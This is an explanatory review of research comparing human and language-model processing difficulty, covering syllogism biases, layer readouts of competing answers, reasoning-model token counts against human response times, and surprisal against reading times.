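*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) offers two explanations for why people and language models make similar reasoning errors. Both judge an argument partly by whether its conclusion is believable, when they should consider only whether it follows from the premises. The models were also less confident on the problems that took people longer, even after the researchers controlled for problem type and accuracy. Models could have copied these errors from text in which people reason badly. The main alternative is that relying on believability may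 help, because most situations that people encounter and most sentences that models predict are believable. The paper proposes varying the objective and the training experience to find out which features matter. It also notes that people learn some of their reasoning habits from other people, so models that learned theirs by imitation might still reason as people do.

Syllogisms can help test whether models only copy people. A syllogism is an argument with two premises, such as "no artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists". Most people conclude that no artists are chemists, which doesn't follow. Only 3% of answers gave the valid conclusion, that some chemists are not artists. *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared people with the PaLM 2 models on the 27 types of syllogism that have a valid conclusion.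 If the models only copied people, they should be about as accurate as people and fail on the same items.

The results only partly fit copying. People were right about half the time and the best model about three quarters of the time. Syllogisms that were hard for the models were also hard for people. The larger models solved several that people usually get wrong, but they were also somewhat more prone to the fallacies that people commit with confidence. Better prediction of human text seems to have removed some human errors and strengthened others. Eisape and colleagues told the models to think step by step in writing, so the results reflect reasoning over many forward passes and don't show how an answer develops across layers.

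Developers usually train a model on a large corpus first (pretraining) and then on examples of instructions and good responses (finetuning). Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked which stage gives models human-like biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They took two pretrained models whose biases differed after finetuning and finetuned each on the other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data, so the instructions are unlikely to be the main source. But pretraining combines a corpus, an objective and an architecture, so the experiment cannot show whether the biases came from the text or from learning to predict it. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model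 on different corpora but judged it too costly.

The way people take photographs can also make image models *less* like people. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) points out that photographers prefer a clear view of their subject, so photographs from the internet contain fewer partly hidden objects than people see in daily life. A model trained on them learns what people like to photograph rather than what they see. Collecting more photographs may not help, because systematic biases in image datasets typically persist as the datasets grow, and models often exploit them, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023).

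A defender of the general-objective hypothesis can correctly answer that data have no effect on a network until an objective determines what it learns from them, but this doesn't show that next-token prediction in particular is needed. Researchers could test this by keeping the objective and editing the corpus so that Springfield became the famous city. If Chicago then no longer led in the early layers, the model's difficulty would depend on how often people write about each city. If training with another objective on the original corpus produced the same early lead for Chicago, next-token prediction would not be necessary for that lead. Even the first result would leave some doubt about inheritance, since people write about Chicago partly because of a fact about the world, its much larger size.

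### Inputs that are hard for anyone

Some inputs may be inherently hard. If a photograph is so blurred that little of the object remains, any person or network classifying it will be uncertain, whatever objective the network was trained on. People and models could find such inputs hard without having anything else in common.

The strongest evidence for this is how much networks agree with one another. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, examined networks that differed in architecture and training. They found that 46.0% of the images in a standard test set were "trivial", meaning that every network got them right, and 11.5% were "impossible", meaning that every network got them wrong even though the label was not at fault. People could predict with 81.4% accuracy which images were trivial for networks and which were impossible.

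Networks trained on the same photographs can also find the same images hard because of what those photographs show. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) examined images of birds that a network classified inconsistently. Some were unclear photographs, which would be hard for anyone. Others showed rare kinds of bird, which would presumably have been easier if the training data had contained more of them.

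People and networks agree only loosely about which images are hard, which suggests that difficulty is not entirely in the input. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that human accuracy was only weakly related to the networks' confidence and to their agreement with one another. Degraded images affect both people and networks, but in the studies that *SNAP* (2025) reviews, human performance fell significantly only at the highest levels of distortion.

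*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared disagreement among people with disagreement among eight models on 10,000 small photographs of objects. People and models matched in only 47.01% of cases, meaning that both groups agreed on a label or both were divided. The underlying counts are more favourable to the explanation, because they show a connection between the two kinds of disagreement. Of the images that divided the models, 85% also divided people, compared with 60% of the images on which all eight models agreed. However, the models were unanimous about 5,044 images on which people disagreed to some extent.

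Intrinsic difficulty poorly explains the cases that led to the hypothesis. The prompt "The capital of Illinois is" is clear, and a table of capitals returns Springfield as easily as Paris. A whale is unambiguously a mammal. These questions are hard only for a system that also strongly associates them with the wrong answer. The difficulty therefore depends on what the learner has experienced as well as on the input, even if anyone who learns about cities from ordinary experience would acquire this association.

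### Correlations that come from the measurement

The most sceptical explanation is that people and models are slow for unrelated reasons that happen to occur in the same items. Suppose people take longer to type long city names, and a model resolves long names late because its vocabulary splits them into unusual pieces. If $H$ is the human response time, $D$ the prediction depth and $L$ the length of the name, and nothing else connects them, then in a linear model their correlations satisfy

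$$r_{HD} = r_{HL}\times r_{DL}$$

If length correlates at 0.6 with response time and at 0.5 with depth (invented figures), response time and depth will correlate at 0.3, even though the two processes have nothing in common. Researchers can test for this by adding length to the regression and checking whether depth still predicts response time.

Researchers can only control for variables they think of. The main regressions in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* control for four measures of the model's final output and for differences between participants. This is a strict test of whether the layers add information beyond the output, but the regressions don't control for any properties of the question or the answer, such as the length of a name.

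But controlling for some of these variables can remove part of the effect under study. If rare words are harder for both people and models because both have had less exposure to them, then rarity is the kind of shared property the hypothesis refers to. Controlling for word length doesn't cause this problem when long words slow people because their eyes have more to take in, since a transformer doesn't read words letter by letter.

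Comparisons with brain recordings carry a further risk because they usually require fitting a mapping with many parameters. Bosch and colleagues warn that this flexibility can hide important differences between systems. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support convergence overall. But when one of those studies compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors had the same number of dimensions, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. This criticism applies much less to prediction depth, which is a single number per item and leaves little room for flexible fitting.

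The best way to answer the artefact explanation would be an experiment that changes only one property of the input, but some existing results already make that explanation less plausible. For instance, the delayed reading times that Riccio and Maturo reported disappeared when they used untrained networks. This counts against word length as the cause, since it is the same whether or not a network has been trained. But the result can't rule out a nuisance variable that affects a model only after training, such as how often a name appears in the corpus.

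### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these explanations can be true. Blurred photographs could be hard for any system, while Chicago could interfere with recalling Springfield because of how often people write about Chicago. Researchers can still distinguish the explanations for a particular likeness, because they differ on which changes would remove it. Proponents have stated only some of the predictions below. The others follow from applying each explanation to processing difficulty, and assume that researchers change one thing at a time.

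The general-objective hypothesis and convergence on the world make the most similar predictions. Under both, a narrow objective should weaken the likeness. Their predictions differ when one general objective replaces another. On the convergence view, any effect of that change on the likeness should shrink as models grow.

| Explanation | The objective changes | The data change | The network is untrained | Models grow | Stimuli are designed to split people from models |
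|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objective | Likeness weakens, most of all under a narrow objective | Likeness survives if the new data make the task equally demanding | No likeness | Likeness increases as models get better at the objective | Likeness holds wherever the objective demands good performance |
| Convergence on the world | Little change between general objectives; narrow ones allow shortcuts | Little change if the data are rich and describe the same world | No likeness | Likeness increases | Splits become rarer in more capable models, and differ from model to model |
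| Overlapping constraints | Likeness falls as the objective departs from human goals | Likeness falls as the data depart from human experience | Some likeness may remain if the architecture resembles the brain | No general trend; likeness may fall once models exceed human limits | Splits are common, and similar models differ from people in the same way |
| Human habits in the data | Little change if the network still learns the same habits | Likeness falls when the habits are removed, or follows the new habits | No likeness | Models reproduce human habits more faithfully, including errors | Splits appear where people have habits that the data do not record |
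| Intrinsic difficulty | No change if the network still performs well | No change if the network still performs well | No likeness, except where the input carries too little information | Models solve more items; those that remain hard are also hard for people | No splits on clear, solvable inputs |
| Artefact | Little change | Little change, unless the nuisance variable comes from the data | Likeness may remain | No trend, or an increase caused by larger fitted mappings | Likeness disappears once the stimuli separate the nuisance variable from the rest |

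## Layer readouts compared with human decisions

The Illinois example comes from experiments in which Hu and colleagues compared models' layer readouts with the speed, accuracy and hesitation of people answering the same questions. Kuribayashi and colleagues had already linked layers to reading times, and Hu and colleagues extended the comparison to decisions between a right and a wrong answer.

Hu and colleagues published the work in two versions. In the first, they ran five studies with three Llama-2 language models and two image models. The second, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tests 20 open models in six domains. Eighteen are language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, and two are small image transformers with 12 layers each.

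### Questions with and without a competing answer

In the five text tasks, only some items have a competing answer. In the capitals task, for example, Illinois has Chicago as a competing answer, while France has none. In the recall version, people typed the capital and the models continued "The capital of Illinois is". In the recognition version, people pressed a key to choose between two cities. The models' prompt also named both cities, and Hu and colleagues averaged the results over the two orders.

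The mouse paths for the animal task came from Kieslich and colleagues, who recorded them in 2020. Of the 19 animals, 13 are typical of their category (such as salmon, a fish) and six are atypical (such as the whale, a mammal). Only the atypical animals have a wrong category that comes to mind easily.

The gender task uses sentences like "The plumber is somebody's grandmother. The plumber is a". The context requires "woman", but the stereotype of the profession favours "man".

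The syllogisms come from *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, a study by Lampinen and colleagues of how a conclusion's believability affects the answers of people and models. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; therefore penguins can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. The false conclusion makes "invalid" a tempting answer, although the instructions say to assume that the premises are true. Logic and belief conflict like this in 48 of the 192 items and agree in another 48. The remaining 96 replace the meaningful words with invented ones such as "pand" and "phrite", so belief cannot help or interfere.

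The sixth domain consists of distorted photographs of objects, with human data that Geirhos and colleagues released in 2021. The photographs have no designated competing answer.

| Task | Items with human data | People | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recall | 42, all with a competing answer | 56 | Accuracy under a strict and a lenient standard, response time, time until typing the final answer, key presses relative to its length, backspaces |
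| Capitals, recognition | The same 42 | 41 | Accuracy, response time |
| Animals | 19, of which 6 have a strong competing answer | 108 | Accuracy, response time, four properties of the mouse path |
| Gender cues | None | None | None |
| Syllogisms | 192 in the full set | Not individually identified in the data | Accuracy, response time |
| Distorted images | 17 sets | 4 to 10 per set | Accuracy, response time |

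Hu and colleagues asked people only about the 42 places that have a competing answer. Their capitals data can therefore show whether human differences among hard items, such as Illinois and Pennsylvania, correlate with differences in the models. They cannot show that people are slower on Illinois than on France, which is the most important comparison. Among the text tasks, only the animals and the syllogisms have human responses to both hard and easy items.

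### Change of mind and time to decision

Both of the main measures use the log-odds of the correct answer against the competing one at each layer:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{correct}) - \log p_\ell(\text{competing})$$

"Change of mind" is the size of the competing answer's largest lead, and it is zero if that answer never leads:

$$\text{change of mind} = \max\big(0,\,-\min_\ell \Delta_\ell\big)$$

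"Time to decision" is their version of prediction depth. It is the first layer from which the same answer leads all the way to the last layer $L$:

$$\text{time to decision} = \min\{\ell : \operatorname{sign}\Delta_k = \operatorname{sign}\Delta_L \text{ for every } k \geq \ell\}$$

The paper's text describes the first layer that meets this condition, which is a minimum, but its formula takes a maximum. The maximum would always be the last layer.

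Suppose a model with six layers has these log-odds (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the correct answer | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.9 | +2.1 |

Change of mind is 1.8, the competing answer's largest lead, which occurs at layer 3. At that layer, the competing answer is about six times as probable as the correct one. The correct answer also leads at layer 1 but loses that lead at layer 2. It stays ahead only from layer 5 onward, so time to decision is 5.

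Together, the two measures can partly separate strong competition from weak knowledge, which prediction depth alone cannot do. In the earlier invented example, the log-odds for Springfield were −1.2 at the first layer and rose by 0.8 per layer, which gives a change of mind of 1.2 and a time to decision of 3. The log-odds for the little-known place were −0.4 at the first layer and rose by 0.1 per layer, which gives a change of mind of 0.4 and a time to decision of 6.

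If something like human interference occurs in models, the competing answer should be further ahead on items like Illinois than on items like France. Hu and colleagues found that the wrong answer appeared to be ahead at first in cases where they expected people to feel a conflict. The exceptions were the gender sentences and the syllogisms, where the change-of-mind measure did not show the expected effect.

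The first version of the paper suggests that the failure on syllogisms reflects the models' poor accuracy, since a model that rarely reaches the right answer has little conflict to resolve on the way to it. All three Llama-2 models performed at about chance on the task as a whole, and people did only slightly better. Belief did affect the readouts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they slightly favoured the correct label when logic and belief agreed, and the wrong label when the two conflicted. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models showed this a little more strongly.

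The gender sentences may have failed for the opposite reason. The word "grandmother" nearly determines the answer, and a model that uses it early would never rate the stereotyped answer far above the correct one. Neither explanation has been tested. The failures mean that an available wrong answer isn't enough on its own to produce the Illinois pattern.

Even where the pattern holds, items with and without a competing answer differ in other ways. People write about the capital of France far more often than the capital of Illinois, so models should know it better. This is less of a problem for change of mind than for time to decision, because weak knowledge alone gives no reason to expect one particular wrong city to take a large lead.

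### What the layers add to the output

When a model's final answer is uncertain, the readouts from its middle layers are often uncertain too. Middle-layer readouts could therefore correlate with human difficulty only because both correlate with the output. To check this, Hu and colleagues tested whether summaries of the whole forward pass predict human behaviour better than the last layer alone.

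Hu and colleagues used 12 summaries of this kind besides change of mind and time to decision. Most either add up a quantity over the layers or record where it changes fastest. In the six-layer example, the positive log-odds add up to 3.2 and the negative ones to 2.9. The steepest rise, 1.5, is between layers 4 and 5. They calculated similar summaries for the probability and rank of the correct answer, and for the entropy of the whole distribution (how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary).

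The most unusual of their quantities, "boosting", measures whether a layer helps the right answer by raising it or by pushing its competitor down. Let $a$ be what a layer adds to the logit of the correct answer and $b$ what it adds to the logit of the competing one. The score is

$$S = \frac{(a-b) + (|a|-|b|)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

A layer that adds 1.0 to Springfield and subtracts 0.2 from Chicago scores about 1.41. A layer that adds 0.2 to Springfield and subtracts 1.0 from Chicago scores only about 0.28, although both layers shift the log-odds by 1.2.

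The test compares a baseline regression with one that adds a single summary of the model's layers. The baseline predicts a human measure, such as response time, from four properties of the last layer: entropy, the rank of the correct answer, its log probability and its log-odds against the competing answer. It includes all interactions between these properties and allows for some participants being faster or more accurate overall than others. For every human measure except accuracy, Hu and colleagues generally used only the trials that people got right.

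They compared the two regressions with a Bayes factor, which states how many times more probable the data are under one model than under the other. For regressions of this type, the software they used approximates it from the likelihoods, with a penalty for the added variable:

$$\log \text{BF} \approx (\log \mathcal{L}_{\text{larger}} - \log \mathcal{L}_{\text{baseline}}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log n$$

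Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under each fitted regression and $n$ is the number of observations. If all 56 people answer all 42 recall questions, $n$ is 2,352 and the penalty is about 3.9. The layer summary therefore has to improve the log-likelihood by more than 3.9 for the Bayes factor to favour including it, and by about 5.0 for the data to be three times as probable with it as without it.

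Many of the summaries passed this test, including change of mind and time to decision. The improvements occurred in both text and vision, and they remained when Hu and colleagues took the baseline measures from the middle layer instead of the last. The advantage therefore comes from more than reading one layer inside the network. Hu and colleagues also repeated the simpler correlations with the tuned lens, for models that have one, and got largely the same results as with the logit lens.

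In the text tasks, the model's confidence in the right answer predicted people's accuracy better than it predicted signs of effort, while its entropy predicted signs of effort better than accuracy. This difference would be less expected if the general difficulty of items explained everything. The pattern did not carry over to images, where entropy explained more of the variation in accuracy than in response time.

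The image results were otherwise fairly consistent. In the first version, entropy summed over the layers of the larger image model improved the prediction of accuracy in 16 of the 17 image sets, and of response time in 12. For the smaller model, the best predictor of response time was the rank of the correct category, also summed over the layers. Hu and colleagues mention supervised training as one possible reason the image models differ from the language models. They also mention that the image models choose among 16 categories rather than tens of thousands of tokens, and that no category was set up as a competitor. Because these differences occur together, the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

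### The strength of the statistical evidence

The Bayes factors probably overstate the evidence. A model's readout for Illinois is the same whoever answers, so a layer summary has at most 42 different values in the recall task, not 2,352. If people are slow on one place for a reason unrelated to the model, such as a name that is hard to spell, all 56 participants tend to be slow on it. The standard remedy is to give every item its own baseline difficulty in the regression. Hu and colleagues did this for the syllogisms, where the data do not identify the participants, but their general regression gives separate baselines only to participants.

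Suppose that stable differences between places account for 5% of the variation that the baseline leaves unexplained (an invented figure). By a rough calculation, a layer summary unrelated to human difficulty would then reach a Bayes factor of three about one time in ten, compared with fewer than two times in a thousand without those differences. The recall task alone allows 1,512 comparisons (14 summaries, 18 language models and six human measures), so many could reach that threshold by chance.

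The animal task has a related problem, because it includes only 19 animals, while four baseline measures with all their interactions can require 15 slopes. With so few animals, almost any additional variable may fit the remaining differences between them by chance.

The results for syllogisms, where the regression does account for differences between items, were uneven in the first version. The smallest Llama-2 model's confidence across its layers improved predictions of people's accuracy, and also of their response time on items that set logic against belief. The largest model's layers helped predict response time but not accuracy, and the middle model's helped with neither. Since all three models were largely guessing, the uneven results might reflect the difficulty of the task more than the stricter regression.

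None of this makes the correlation spurious. Hu and colleagues also correlated the layer summaries with human averages for each item, which avoids counting the same item dozens of times, and found that measures of competition were often strongly related to human behaviour. But those correlations don't control for the output. Agreement across 18 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers compared every model with the same people on the same questions, so an oddity in the 42 places would affect every comparison. A larger set of new places, some with a famous rival to the capital and some without, would test the result much better than more models.

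### Larger models are not always more human-like

As with reading times, larger models did not always predict people better, although they usually predict text better. The effect of size depended on the task:

- For recognising capitals and judging syllogisms, larger models tended to explain more of the variation in human accuracy and response time.
- For recalling capitals, the gains from size levelled off.
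- For categorising animals, larger models explained *less* of the variation in every group of human measures.

The models most likely to show interference from a competing answer were mid-sized ones.

This makes sense if the Illinois pattern appears only at a particular level of knowledge. A small model may have learned that Chicago is important but not that Springfield is the capital, so it ranks Chicago higher throughout. A somewhat larger model has learned the capital but needs many layers to rank Springfield above Chicago. In a very large model, the association between Illinois and Springfield may be so strong that Chicago never ranks first. If so, better prediction makes a model first more like a person and then less, though this explanation goes beyond what Hu and colleagues tested.

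The answers of earlier models followed a similar pattern. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) found that human-like intuitive errors appeared as OpenAI's GPT models grew, then disappeared in ChatGPT. Hu and colleagues regard their findings as extending this work to more models and to the forward pass. The comparison is limited because ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in how OpenAI trained it as well as in scale.

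This result best fits the overlapping-constraints explanation from the previous section, because that explanation allows models to become less like people once they exceed human limits. The result is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the general-objective hypothesis. A defender of that hypothesis could reply that people's own knowledge of state capitals is limited, so they should be compared with a model at the same level. To test that, researchers would have to match models and people on accuracy, then check whether the objective makes any further difference.

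### What the experiments imply about objectives

In the first version of the paper, Hu and colleagues rightly say that their results demonstrate "*prediction* of human measures, but not yet *explanation*". Their experiments support the claim that difficulty for people and models is correlated, with the reservations above about items and statistics. The contrast between items with and without a competing answer also gives some support to the claim that shared input properties cause the correlation, though that support would be stronger if they had collected human data on both kinds of capital.

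The paper doesn't test the claim about objectives directly, because no experiment in the main text or appendix changes a model's objective while keeping the rest of the model fixed. According to the appendix, the 18 language models come from six families, and their training data range from 40 gigabytes of text to over 15 trillion tokens. This variety helps show that the correlation isn't peculiar to one model, but it doesn't show which feature of the models produces the correlation.

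The results apply to open base models, which are trained on text but not yet finetuned into assistants. The largest is Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The results don't cover the closed frontier models of 2026, and outside researchers usually can't run layer readouts on those models because they lack access to the hidden states. Because the effect of size is uneven, extrapolating from the open models to the closed ones would be a guess.

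### Counting the tokens of reasoning models

Researchers can measure effort in some newer models without looking inside the network. Large reasoning models write a chain of thought before answering, and they can write more for harder problems. Unlike prediction depth, the length of this text reflects how much computation the model used.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues compared the length of the text a reasoning model writes for a problem with human response times. Their preprint covered four reasoning domains. Yueqing Hu and Wang (not the Jennifer Hu of the layer experiments) report the results of the published version, which covered seven tasks, in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026). Within a task, the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote for a problem correlated with human response time at 0.57 on average.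 Across the seven tasks, average token count and average response time correlated at 0.97.

The problems that demand the most processing from the models only partly match those that take people the longest, so MIT News overstated the result when it called them "the very same problems." Within a task, the correlation of 0.57 means that the model's token counts account for about a third of the variation in people's times. The correlation of 0.97 across tasks rests on only seven points, and an ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to nearly 1. Tasks can also differ in how much text there is to read, which would slow people and might lengthen the model's reasoning for unrelated reasons.

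Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, took account of this problem. Abductive reasoning is the search for the best explanation of incomplete evidence. In one problem, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Participants had to decide whether Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or his phone had rung during a performance. The second explanation explains more. Arthur chose such problems because their difficulty can't be judged from their form. With syllogisms, a model could have learned that certain combinations of "some" and "not" usually need a longer answer, and then write more without any real search.

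In the study, 120 people each answered 40 of the 160 problems. The length of a problem correlated at 0.669 with response time, so Arthur removed the part of both response times and token counts that length could predict, then correlated the remainders. The correlation was still positive for all seven reasoning models, ranging from 0.229 to 0.552. The models and people also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5% of the time on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it got wrong.

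With two options, 47.8% is slightly worse than guessing. Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence that the models had not simply memorised the answers, though he cannot rule out that they had seen the problems. The errors could also come from problems whose answer key is doubtful. If two explanations are about equally good, people and models will both have difficulty choosing and will both be marked wrong about half the time, so their agreement is not evidence of how either reasons. This is more likely in this dataset because its creators used an earlier language model to select the pairs of explanations that were hardest to tell apart.

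Larger models did not do better here either. A GPT-OSS model with 20 billion parameters had the second-highest correlation, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion and Kimi-K2 with about a trillion. Chance variation in how much a model writes also lowered the correlations. Arthur ran three models repeatedly with some randomness in token choice and averaged the output lengths for each problem. This raised the correlation for the 20-billion-parameter model from 0.41 to 0.55. A single run seems to resemble a single participant, since both are noisier than an average.

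### Whether token counts measure effort

Critics have disputed that the length of the text measures effort. According to Hu and Wang, Vankov and colleagues observed that models write at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2 and that changing the reasoning effort setting made little difference to accuracy in five of six tasks, and concluded that models may have learned to be verbose. Yueqing Hu had argued separately that the text might only prepare the model's next tokens without describing the computation. Dujmović compared the original argument to inferring that a bird and a car work in the same way because they perform similarly.

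Another reason for caution in Arthur's paper is that models do better on some tasks when they write meaningless filler tokens, and reasoning in garbled or mixed language can still help. The additional forward passes can evidently be useful even when the words are not. This is a stronger reason to doubt the text as a record of the model's reasoning than to doubt the token count as a measure of computation. De Varda and colleagues replied along similar lines, claiming only that models and people both do more processing on the same problems in a way that calls for an explanation, not that they use the same algorithm.

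Hu and Wang tested whether the correlation with human response times depends on how much effort a model is told to spend. They ran two GPT-OSS models on six tasks at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation hardly changed. They conclude that the models learned during training how to divide their effort among problems. But the effort setting changed the length of the text very little, and for arithmetic practically not at all. Before presenting the results, Hu and Wang say that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change the length. Their Bayes factors, between 0.41 and 0.43, were also inconclusive.

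Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more useful because they compare problems that differ in a known way. For example, 27 + 45 requires carrying a digit and 23 + 45 doesn't. They examined four such properties: carrying, subtraction instead of addition, three numbers instead of two, and two digits instead of one. They tested each one with problems written in numerals and in words, using both models at all three effort settings. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder kind of problem, which also took people longer to answer.

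This comes closer to testing shared input properties than a correlation across mixed problems does. The comparison between two and three numbers is the weakest evidence, since a longer sum has more to read and write down. Carrying is better evidence because it adds a mental step without adding a number to the problem. It slowed people reliably when the problems were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. However, an effect that is significant in one format and not in the other doesn't establish that the formats differ, so the match by format remains tentative.

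### What reinforcement learning adds to the question

Developers first train reasoning models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, as judged by an automatic check. Neither objective includes information about how long people take.

The reward favours using more computation on hard problems, whereas ordinary next-token prediction does not favour this within a forward pass. If three lines of working are enough for an easy sum and a hard one needs twenty, a model that always writes three lines will lose reward on the hard one. The benefit of being brief on the easy sum is less certain, because it depends on whether developers limit or penalise length, or whether unnecessary steps introduce errors. The similarity in token counts could therefore come from the reward even if next-token prediction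 produced the similarity in the layers, so evidence for one similarity is not automatically evidence for the other.

Arthur's study compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the specialised training in reasoning. Arthur asked V3 to think step by step so that it would also write out its working. V3's correlation with human response times was 0.197, the lowest of the eight models, against 0.327 for R1, but the difference was not statistically reliable ($p = 0.217$). Arthur's test treats the two correlations as if they came from separate sets of data, although both models answered the same problems and he compared them with the same people. A test that took this into account might detect a smaller difference. On this evidence, some of the likeness is present without the specialised training, and how much reinforcement learning adds is uncertain.

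In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns by next-token prediction to reproduce the reasoning texts of a stronger "teacher", with no reward for correct answers. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), by Yueqing Hu and others, found that the average correlation with human response times was 0.640 for the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and 0.341 for the distilled models ($p = 0.044$). Students can copy the form of long reasoning without copying how the teacher distributes it over easy and hard problems.

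Hu and Wang take this as a sign that the likeness emerges from reinforcement learning. If so, the training objective matters a great deal, and next-token prediction isn't enough even when the model is trained to predict suitable reasoning. But the distilled models are also smaller than their teacher and started from other pretrained models, and a less able model may need to write at length where the teacher does not. Researchers could make a much cleaner comparison by training two copies of one pretrained model, one by reinforcement learning and the other by imitation, until both solved equally many problems, and then comparing their token counts with human response times.

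Such an experiment could also link token counts to layer readouts. Arthur suggests, as do Hu and Wang, looking at how deep in the network the predictions for individual tokens settle, as well as counting the tokens. A model might follow human difficulty in how many forward passes it makes, in how processing unfolds within each pass, or in both, and the two training objectives might affect these differently.

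## Layer readouts compared with reading times

Reading allows a much larger test than questions about capitals. Every word in a text is a test item, next-token prediction applies directly to each one, and researchers have reading times for tens of thousands of words. Most studies have compared these times with surprisal from the model's final output. Layer readouts let researchers test whether the earlier layers explain anything about reading times that the final output doesn't.

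### Surprisal from the final layer

Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, used eye-tracking data from people who read the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles in their native languages. They fitted two regressions to the time that readers spent on each word. The baseline used properties such as the word's length, and the other regression also used its surprisal. They then compared the two on words they had held back from the fitting:

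$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big[\log f_{\text{with surprisal}}(y_t) - \log f_{\text{baseline}}(y_t)\big]$$

Here $y_t$ is the reading time of word $t$, and $f(y_t)$ is the probability density that a regression assigns to it. A positive $\Delta$ means surprisal helps predict reading times.

Surprisal improved the predictions in all eleven languages. Seven of these are Indo-European, and the other four are Korean, Turkish, Hebrew and Finnish. In most of the languages, reading times also depended on a word's expected surprisal, which is calculated from the model's predictions before the word appears. This suggests that readers partly decide in advance how long to spend on a word.

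In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) examined how reading time varies with word predictability in six English datasets with over 2.2 million data points. If prediction only let readers do part of the work on a word in advance, the time saved would be proportional to the word's probability. A drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/4 would then slow readers considerably, while a drop from 1/50 to 1/100 would make almost no difference. If reading time instead increases linearly with surprisal, both drops slow readers equally, since each halves the probability. The data favoured a linear relationship with surprisal, even though the regression was flexible enough to learn either curve.

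The time people take to read a word therefore increases roughly in proportion to the word's contribution to the training loss. This is strong evidence that difficulty for people and difficulty for models are correlated, and it seems to imply that models with a lower loss should predict reading times better.

### Larger models fit reading times worse

Wilcox, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Quality Correlates with Psychometric Predictive Power in Multiple Languages*, state this expectation and report a correlation that supports it. Several earlier studies of English, which used smaller models, had also found that better language models fit reading times better. But in the data of Shain and colleagues, GPT-2 small fit reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text more accurately.

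*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) provides the most systematic evidence. It tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, whose members differ mainly in size, against self-paced reading times for ten stories and eye-tracking data for 67 newspaper editorials. Within every family, surprisal from larger models improved predictions of reading times less than surprisal from smaller models did. Five of the six trends (three families on two sets of texts) were statistically significant, and the sixth, for GPT-2 on the stories, had a $p$ value of 0.07.

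Oh and Schuler traced the problem to particular words. Regressions based on the larger models predicted reading times that were too short for nouns and adjectives, especially names, and too long for function words such as conjunctions. Suppose a surname has 8 bits of surprisal under a small model but only 2 bits under a large one that saw the full name many times in training. A reader who has never heard of the person will not expect the surname and will slow down. A regression based on the large model can compensate only by predicting longer times elsewhere, which makes its predictions too long for words that are easy to read.

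Models in the same family share most of their architecture and training data, so comparing them tests the general-objective hypothesis almost directly. Its prediction that better models are more human-like fails at the final output once models exceed a certain size.

Better prediction doesn't always make a model less like people. Across model families, the 125-million-parameter OPT model predicted both text and reading times better than the similarly sized GPT-2 small. The result more likely arises because the objective encourages models to learn everything that helps predict internet text, including facts that few readers know. Models would then pass through a stage of human-like expectations as they improve, much as mid-sized models showed the most interference between capitals and famous cities.

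### Inner layers of large models

Alternatively, the likeness may still be present in large models but no longer visible at the output. To test this, Kuribayashi and colleagues calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 models and compared it with 17 sets of human data. The table shows some of their logit lens results, averaged over models. The figures are improvements in log-likelihood multiplied by 1,000 and are comparable only within a row.

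| Human data | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-paced reading, Natural Stories | 23.6 | 23.8 | 21.2 | 13.4 | 7.1 |
| Gaze duration, Dundee newspaper corpus | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.4 | 15.1 | 10.4 |
| Maze task, Natural Stories | 1.6 | 4.3 | 8.2 | 18.2 | 31.8 |
| N400, Federmeier and colleagues | 0.9 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23.2 | 27.7 |

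Early layers fit the data from ordinary reading better than late layers did. Late layers fit better for the Maze task, in which people have to choose each next word, and for the N400 in this dataset. The two rows for Natural Stories are the most informative because the text is the same and only the task differs. Their best-fitting layers are at opposite ends of the network.

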